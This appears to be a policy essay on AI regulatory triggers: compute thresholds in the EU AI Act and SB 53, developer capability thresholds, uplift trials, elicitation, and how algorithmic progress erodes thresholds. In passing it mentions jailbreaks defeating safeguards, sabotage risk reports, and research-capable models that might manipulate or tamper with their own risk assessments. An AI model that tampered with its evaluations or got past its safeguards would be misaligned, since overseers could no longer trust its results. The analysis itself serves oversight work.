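Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as a first filter, which has to sort many models cheaply and early. Other measures, such as capability tests or effective compute, may indicate danger more accurately. But training compute is the only candidate that correlates with ability, that developers can estimate before training, and that outsiders can at least partly check.

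Training compute also tracks cost. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP is expensive, so a high threshold automatically exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler expect this protection to weaken as computing gets cheaper. California's lawmakers added a revenue test in 2025, apparently because they already considered the protection insufficient.

In their account, the filter is meant to help the regulator identify models that might cause large-scale harm, and to make companies spend an appropriate amount on understanding them. The tests that follow should normally determine the safeguards. They also want most AI regulation to be unrelated to training compute, and they rely partly on other laws to deal with small, specialised models that are dangerous.

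This argument is convincing for a duty to notify but weaker for heavier duties, because it shows only that compute figures are available sooner than better evidence. By this standard, SB 53 uses its threshold more cautiously than the AI Act does, since California leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer's own framework. But a threshold used in either way is useful only if it is set at roughly the right level.

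### Choosing and changing the number

Lawmakers chose the numbers by looking at the leading models of the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the initial 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. California's legislature wanted to reach "the very most advanced" systems without burdening companies whose systems were less advanced, but its findings include no calculation to support 10^26. If the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals about 20 months of growth.

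Neither number marks a level at which models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler thought the risk at any given amount of compute was too uncertain to identify such a level. The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models whose providers must supply basic documentation and have a copyright policy. The Commission based that figure on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had firmer grounds for this threshold because examples of general-purpose models are easier to find than examples of catastrophic risk.

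A number chosen this way needs regular revision, as the Institute for Law & AI argued in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and add benchmarks or other indicators when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the figure was unchanged in the July text.

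The right to contest the presumption can make up for some of this delay. Because the legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, a model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has a better argument for exemption each year, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. But exemptions are meant to be exceptional under the Act. This is workable when a handful of companies have models above the threshold, and much less so when dozens of models each need their own decision.

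California's procedure is slower. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department took public comments until June 2026. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is to use, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. These criteria favour keeping compute in the definition, even if the department recommends a different number.

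## How does a capability trigger work?

A compute threshold can select a model for examination, but someone still has to find out what the model can do and which safeguards it needs. With a capability trigger, the developer describes a danger, decides how much ability would make it serious, tests the model for that ability, judges the results and adds safeguards if needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of these steps. Its trigger for biological weapons is a useful example.

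### From threat to safeguards

The process begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, what stops them now and how bad the result would be. For biological weapons, Anthropic focused on people with only a basic scientific education, a very large group that lacks specialist expertise. A model that supplied that expertise could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. The company also had to argue that it had not overlooked some other substantial threat.

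The next step is to set a threshold for significant help. Anthropic compared what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The hypothetical attacker has money and up to a year, but no specialist training at the start. The baseline stays at 2023 for the same reason that a multiplier's baseline is fixed. If it moved forward, small gains could add up without any model crossing the threshold.

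Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard and that it was unsure exactly where the threshold should be. It therefore kept a list of specific abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and planned to share it with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum but not with the public. Keeping the list secret is reasonable because it could guide an attacker, but it means outsiders know the threshold only roughly.

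Then Anthropic tested the model and wrote up the case that it was safely below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If it was, Anthropic kept the existing safeguards; otherwise, it would move the model to its level 3 safeguards and test it again to confirm that it did not need level 4, because a model that has passed one threshold may have passed the next.

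Anthropic then had to show separately that the safeguards were adequate. For example, tests with people acting as realistic attackers had to show that such attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from the model consistently. Anthropic also matched its security measures to the threat. The measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, partly because the bioweapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats the safeguards, was more likely to lead to such widespread use than a theft. If the full safeguards were not ready, the company could use stopgaps, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model for biology. If those were also inadequate, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

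Safeguards can also fail after a trigger has worked. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has two, called High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the entry below comes from the September 2025 version of its framework.

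| Threshold | Ability, in brief | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls and weight security at least as strong as its present level 3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections of the same strength over more uses; advice to policymakers on the likeliest threats |
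| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Safeguards before release, and security for the weights |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security for the weights, and a reviewed safety case before release |

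A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's earlier alert thresholds, the company must plan its response, for instance by speeding up work on mitigations, but it does not have to apply the full safeguards.

OpenAI's two levels also apply to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

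Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. For itself, it promises only protections at least as strong as level 3. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally" because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards.

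Anthropic does promise to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is taking comparable care and its own precautions do not yet match theirs. The trigger still depends on capability, but the strictest response now also depends on other companies.

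### Kinds of evidence

Automated question sets are the cheapest kind of test. Testers might give a model hundreds of questions about laboratory methods and compare its score with that of human specialists. Developers can run these tests on every version of a model during training. A low score is fairly reassuring, provided the testers have brought out the model's full ability. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may give the textbook answer and still be of little use to a beginner working in a laboratory.

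In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge whether its advice on the difficult steps is correct and would save an attacker time. They can spot plausible answers that would fail in practice, including some that an automated marker may miss. But few people are qualified to do this, their judgements differ, and an expert's results are a poor guide to how much the model would help a novice, who wouldn't know which questions to ask.

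An uplift trial is the test that most closely matches the threshold's wording. Testers set two groups the same task, give one group the model and the other ordinary resources, and compare the results. Testers can't ask participants to build a weapon, so the participants write plans or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

Anthropic ran such a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points, so access to Claude multiplied the average score by about 2.5. Anthropic reckoned that a multiple of 5 would mean significant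 additional risk and a multiple of 2.8 or less minimal risk.

The trial shows that the model helped a good deal with planning. It is much weaker evidence of whether a novice could carry out the plan, since it did not test practical skill. The trial also lasted only two days, while the threat model allows a year, and an attacker with that much time might learn to get more out of the model.

### Elicitation

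All three kinds of evidence depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will fail a test on them, but someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals. Version 2.2 therefore required tests on models that had not been trained to refuse. It also required testers to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use.

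Even simple techniques can change a test result. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a tester who gives it one attempt will usually see it fail. A tester who gives it ten independent attempts and keeps the best has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing at least one success. An attacker gets the same benefit only if they can tell which answer is right, which is easy for code that either runs or crashes and much harder for a biological procedure.

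Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 review that some of its tests had not used this technique, known as best-of-N, or had not let the model reason step by step before answering. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. The first version of its policy had called for using 1% of compute on elicitation. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to match the effort expected of real adversaries, which is a better standard but harder for an outsider to check.

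Testers must also allow for later improvements to a model. Under version 2.2, a model passed only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in methods available to a moderately resourced group. Anthropic included this condition because an attacker might steal a model and improve it months after the tests.

### The burden of proof

A trigger can require stricter safeguards when tests show that a model is dangerous, or when they fail to show that it is safe. Version 2.2 used the second rule. If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

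If both averages in the Opus 4 trial were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the multiple could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Such extremes are unlikely, but they show how uncertain the results of a small trial are. Because the trial could not prove whether the effect reached fivefold, a rule that required proof that it did would have left the old safeguards in place, while a rule that required proof that it didn't would have led to new ones. Anthropic considered all its tests together, found that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help novices in this way, and activated its level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

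The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test well. A trial with four times as many participants would have roughly halved the margins of error. With the same averages, the range for the multiple would then have been about 1.8 to 3.8, well below 5, and the developer would have had a better case for keeping the old safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of stricter safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for better tests if doubt counts as crossing, but is better off with weak tests if only proof of danger counts.

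The stricter rule causes more false alarms. Anthropic expected that for a substantial period its models might need the safeguards because the company could not rule the risk out, even though they were not demonstrably close to a threshold. More false alarms are acceptable where the harm could be catastrophic and the safeguards are narrow, such as filters on a small part of biology. They are harder to accept when the required response is to stop training.

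Ruling out a danger also gets harder as models improve. Version 2.2 had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could easily rule this out by showing that a model could not manage a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do those tasks, this test no longer worked. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, similar to the case it would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to deal with the doubt, though it works best when the response takes as little effort as writing a report.

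The present policy is less strict on this point. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so doubt alone no longer counts as crossing the threshold. Under the industry-wide recommendations, the burden is still on a developer past a threshold to make a strong argument that its systems are safe.

### Thresholds defined by the speed of progress

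The research threshold is an unusual hybrid, because a model's ability to automate AI research shows up partly in how fast later models improve. Version 2.2 placed its upper research threshold at "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of ordinary progress in one. For the ordinary rate, Anthropic multiplied its estimates of annual growth between 2018 and 2024:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35.

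Two years of growth at that rate give a factor of 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would therefore cross the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year in the effective compute of the world's most capable model.

The arithmetic is correct apart from the generous rounding, but squaring magnifies any error in the informal figure of 3. The threshold would be about 550 if post-training added a factor of 2 a year, and about 2,200 if it added a factor of 4.

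Version 3.0 described the test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the rate of progress in version 3.1. Doubling productivity is easier. If progress depended equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, doubling researchers' productivity alone would multiply the rate of progress by √2, or about 1.4. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the rate.

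Version 3.4 revised the test again. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. These two baselines replace the 2018–2024 average.

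Because of that second comparison, AI could double the pace of research without meeting the test. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, so AI has doubled the pace, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excludes this case deliberately because it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding.

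In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had already crossed the threshold, although Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. With a baseline of ninefold growth a year, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth and a factor of 2 would mean 81-fold, and no current measure of effective compute can reliably distinguish the two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had already crossed the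 threshold.

Measurements of speed also arrive late, because researchers have already done the work by the time better models appear in the data. The words "or expect" let Anthropic act sooner, and in November 2026 it declared the threshold met based on its forecasts. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, especially when the company keeps the supporting figures private.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a speed test, for its Critical level of self-improvement. It requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling and will probably trigger later.

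### Where capability triggers fall short

A test saturates when models score near the maximum, and it can then no longer distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. The post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, and that Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its low risk rating for automated research. A developer can write harder tests, but these take longer to design and mark, and experts may disagree about the answers.

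Good testing and strong safeguards are also expensive. Anthropic expected its level 3 security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced around Astra adds about 20% in computing overhead. Because these frameworks are voluntary, a developer that could not afford these measures could set an easier threshold.

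The developer also controls most of the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that elects much of the company's board asks for it. One such review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so readers cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusions.

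Anthropic warns that models capable of automating research might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate it. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that capability threshold, including a careful check for whether the models have tampered with the results.

Finally, by the time test results arrive, the developer has spent much of the training budget and staff may already be using the model internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move part of the decision into training, though the documents would still have to rely on forecasts of what the finished model could do.

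## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken a compute threshold?

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less training compute each year, so models just under a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t.

An ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 after 2.1 years if g is 3, and after one year if g is 10. An ability that would have needed that much compute in October 2023, when the 10^26 threshold was set, would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 if g has been 3 throughout, or about 8 × 10^22 if it has been 10. In the first case, a regulator could still catch a model with that ability by lowering the threshold to about a third of the EU's. In the second, the model would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission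 uses to help identify general-purpose models.

### Estimates of g

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study by the research group Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They collected text-prediction results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, which in its basic form is

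L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/T^β.

Here L is the loss, N and T are again parameters and tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and token count for more each year, and fitted the rate of improvement to the results. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The study covers only pretraining. It also implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, although the data contain no direct example of a gain even half that size.

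*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores instead of loss. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score, then uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the method stays the same. It attributes any further improvement in leading models to better methods. Its central estimate of g is about 6, but the three generations separately give 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

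A regulator mainly needs to know how soon a smaller training run can match an ability that a larger one has already produced. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures this by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach each score on a combined index of benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. The results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, so neither average deserves much confidence. A critic in the comments added that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but still thought that an estimate of 3-fold a year was too low and forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

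Other researchers question whether past gains will continue at the same rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models one at a time and found that most saved little compute. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. That switch saved much more compute in large models than in small ones. The switch and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Their overall estimate of g was about 2.1.

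This matters because the erosion formula assumes that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that reduces the compute needed by 2x at 10^15 FLOP and by 1,000x at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that scaled up between these levels over several years would seem to have become 500 times more efficient, even if nobody had invented anything in the meantime. The compute needed for any given ability would have fallen only once, when the method first appeared. Using the apparent yearly gain as g would therefore exaggerate how fast a fixed threshold weakens.

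The evidence for this explanation comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated far beyond that to the scale of leading models. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, adds that abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale alone cannot explain that, so the review suggests better data as a more likely cause.

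*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) describes an experiment that supports this. Patel and Han combined published training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was only 1.57x a year, but the runs were tiny and included no reinforcement learning. If data matters this much, g will also vary by subject.

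| Source | What it measures | g per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public methods and data, tiny models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, extrapolated from small models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 1.3 years |
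| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 | 1 year |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least compute for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

The low estimates mostly leave out post-training, while the highest depend on benchmarks that developers have reason to optimise for. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, also wrote the 2026 review, which gives a best guess of 10 with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A regulator could reasonably plan for a tenfold fall every one to two years, but should be prepared for a faster or slower one.

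These rates are easy to confuse with the falling price of using AI. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year, but that figure also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects from an earlier fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms for running models. Even that rate doesn't measure g, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on much more text, which may take more training compute for the same ability.

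### What a count of one training run leaves out

The EU and Californian rules count reinforcement learning towards the total, but an operation spent on it can add much more ability than one spent on pretraining. According to a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute. If a developer pretrains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total rises by a quarter, to 2.5 × 10^25, but on some tests the model may perform like one pretrained with 2 × 10^26. The gain is largest in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the same total can indicate different levels of ability in different subjects. Regulators can't correct for this with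 a conversion rate, because developers publish too little about their post-training compute to estimate one reliably.

Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The training total leaves out the computation used when a model runs. A model can do better on a hard task if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, although each further improvement usually takes several times as much computation as the last. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 newsletter article, suggested that thresholds could take this computation into account. Adding it to the training total would achieve little, because a single dangerous task would barely change the total, and adding up all the model's users would mostly measure its popularity.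 At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to write 100 million tokens. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 300,000 times as much.

A better solution is to test the model with different amounts of computation. In *AI #172*, the blogger Zvi endorses a proposal that safety frameworks include such tests and estimates of what the model could do with larger budgets. Zvi also thinks a developer should reassess the model if it later offers a mode that uses much more computation than the original tests did.

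When a model is distilled from a larger one, the EU's total also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. In an example from Epoch AI's review, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger language model it was distilled from, while using about 3% of BERT's training compute. This way of counting makes distillation look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. If a regulator also counts the larger model's training, even a very weak distilled model could exceed the threshold.

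Distillation is more worrying for the spread of a dangerous ability than for its first appearance. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper but does not by itself take a developer beyond that level. The large model therefore has to exist first, and its training compute or test results may already have alerted the regulator. But its safeguards don't automatically carry over to the small model distilled from it, which may belong to another company.

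### Do the largest developers still get there first?

Hooker warns that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete, largely because of these changes. If small new models keep overtaking large old ones, training compute will become a worse and worse guide to what a model can do. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

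Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that a high threshold should still catch the models that first reach new abilities. Better methods help small developers reach abilities that used to be too expensive, but the largest developers can apply the same methods to far more compute, so they should get there first. Everyone else then has some time to prepare before the ability spreads. By the erosion formula, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would reach the same ability 4.2 years later if g is 3, and two years later if g is 10. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this argument, since they imply that developers with the most compute also gain the most from new algorithms.

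More recent models fit the argument less well. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress among leading models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

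OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest users of compute, so Pilz, Heim and Brown still seem right that large developers tend to lead. But a company can also use its compute for experiments, synthetic data and several smaller models, and its best model may not come from its largest training run. Their argument now supports a threshold based on a developer's total compute or spending more than one based on a single model's training compute.

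### Moving or replacing the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve, so that it keeps covering models of a given ability. But that ability may become less dangerous as society gets better at defending itself, so Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenfold cut that makes up for only one or two years of progress. After two more years with a g of 10, the threshold would have to fall to 10^23 FLOP, which would cover models with only about a billion parameters. Long before then, the regulator would need something like California's revenue test.

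Raising the threshold makes sense if the main concern is unfamiliar abilities in the largest models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes testing one generation of models and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. This keeps the number of regulated developers small, but it relies on the tests catching dangers and on new dangers appearing first in the largest training runs. It also doesn't address dangerous abilities that appear in a large model and later become available in smaller ones. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this objection and adds that the few companies left above the threshold already test their models extensively.

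An indexed threshold would move automatically. Heim and Koessler suggest, for example, setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. The regulator wouldn't have to keep revising it, but someone would have to know how much compute the largest model took, which companies usually keep secret. One wasteful training run could also exempt everybody else. If a developer used 10^27 FLOP on a mediocre model, the threshold would rise to 10^26 FLOP, and a much better model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below it.

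The regulator could instead index the threshold to algorithmic progress, but it would have to choose a value for g. Starting from 10^26, three years of reductions would bring the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 if g is 3 and to 10^23 if g is 10. A threshold that followed the fourfold yearly growth in leading training runs would instead rise to 6.4 × 10^27 over the same period. With so much disagreement over both the rate and the direction, frequent review by a regulator that can change the threshold seems safer than a formula.

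Effective compute would account for better methods without requiring a forecast of g. However, the regulator would have to choose a performance measure, as Anthropic did, and an older method for comparison. The choice of older method can greatly change the result. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, the same series of models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but shows no yearly gain relative to a standard transformer. Among performance measures, pretraining loss is fairly hard to manipulate, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Benchmarks do reflect reinforcement learning, but their results vary with the prompts and tools that testers allow.

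Checking the result would be harder still. A cloud provider's records of chip use do not show how efficient the customer's methods are. The regulator would need access to the finished model, a trustworthy set of tests and a scaling curve for the older method. It would have to train the models for that curve itself or rely on the developer's figures, which could reveal trade secrets if published. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but not yet for regulation. A regulator with enough access and expertise to verify effective compute could probably test the model for dangerous abilities directly.

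## Do dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, and does training loss predict them?

A trigger based on scale gives useful warning only if abilities grow predictably between tests. A safety buffer cannot help if an ability goes from negligible to dangerous between one test and the next. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often such jumps happen. Their work also led them to look for a better predictor of ability than compute. One candidate is pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 as a basis for limiting AI development.

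### Sudden jumps or harsh scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They plotted the test scores of five model families against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose steeply. The rise began at different amounts of compute in different models. OpenAI's GPT-3 began to get simple arithmetic right at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23.

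Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produces many of these jumps. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right, so a model that improves from one correct digit to three on a four-digit answer still scores zero. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct GPT-3's answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models were already better than chance, but succeeded too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest.

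Long tasks have the same effect. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model with accuracy p at each step completes the task with probability p^100. At 99% accuracy per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 92% | 0.02% |
| 96% | 1.7% |
| 98% | 13% |
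| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |

If each fourfold increase in effective compute halved the error rate, these five rows would represent successive tests under a 4x rule. With 100 attempts per test, testers who recorded only completed tasks would probably see no successes in the first two tests, then one or two, then 13, then 37. If they also recorded errors at each step of the task, they would see the error rate halve from one test to the next and could forecast the later results from the earlier ones.

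Schaeffer and colleagues' finding helps testers choose a finer measure, but it does not show that the danger grows gradually. An attacker gains little from a plan that fails at four steps in a hundred, so the all-or-nothing score may better reflect the harm. The example is also simpler than real work, because models can raise their success rate by noticing and correcting mistakes, and one very hard step may matter more than the other 99.

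*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size or compute. The researchers trained models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and tested them at intervals during training on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss had similar scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed. On some tasks, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed near the level of random guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to rise. The pattern persisted under smoother scoring, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump.

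These results suggest that loss is a better predictor than compute, because loss already reflects improvements in methods and data. But Du and colleagues used the same training data and tokeniser (the software that divides text into tokens) throughout, and they found the 2.2 level only after testing models on both sides of it. They also used ordinary academic tests, and nobody has published a comparable curve linking loss to the ability to help with a biological weapon.

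### Forecasting abilities

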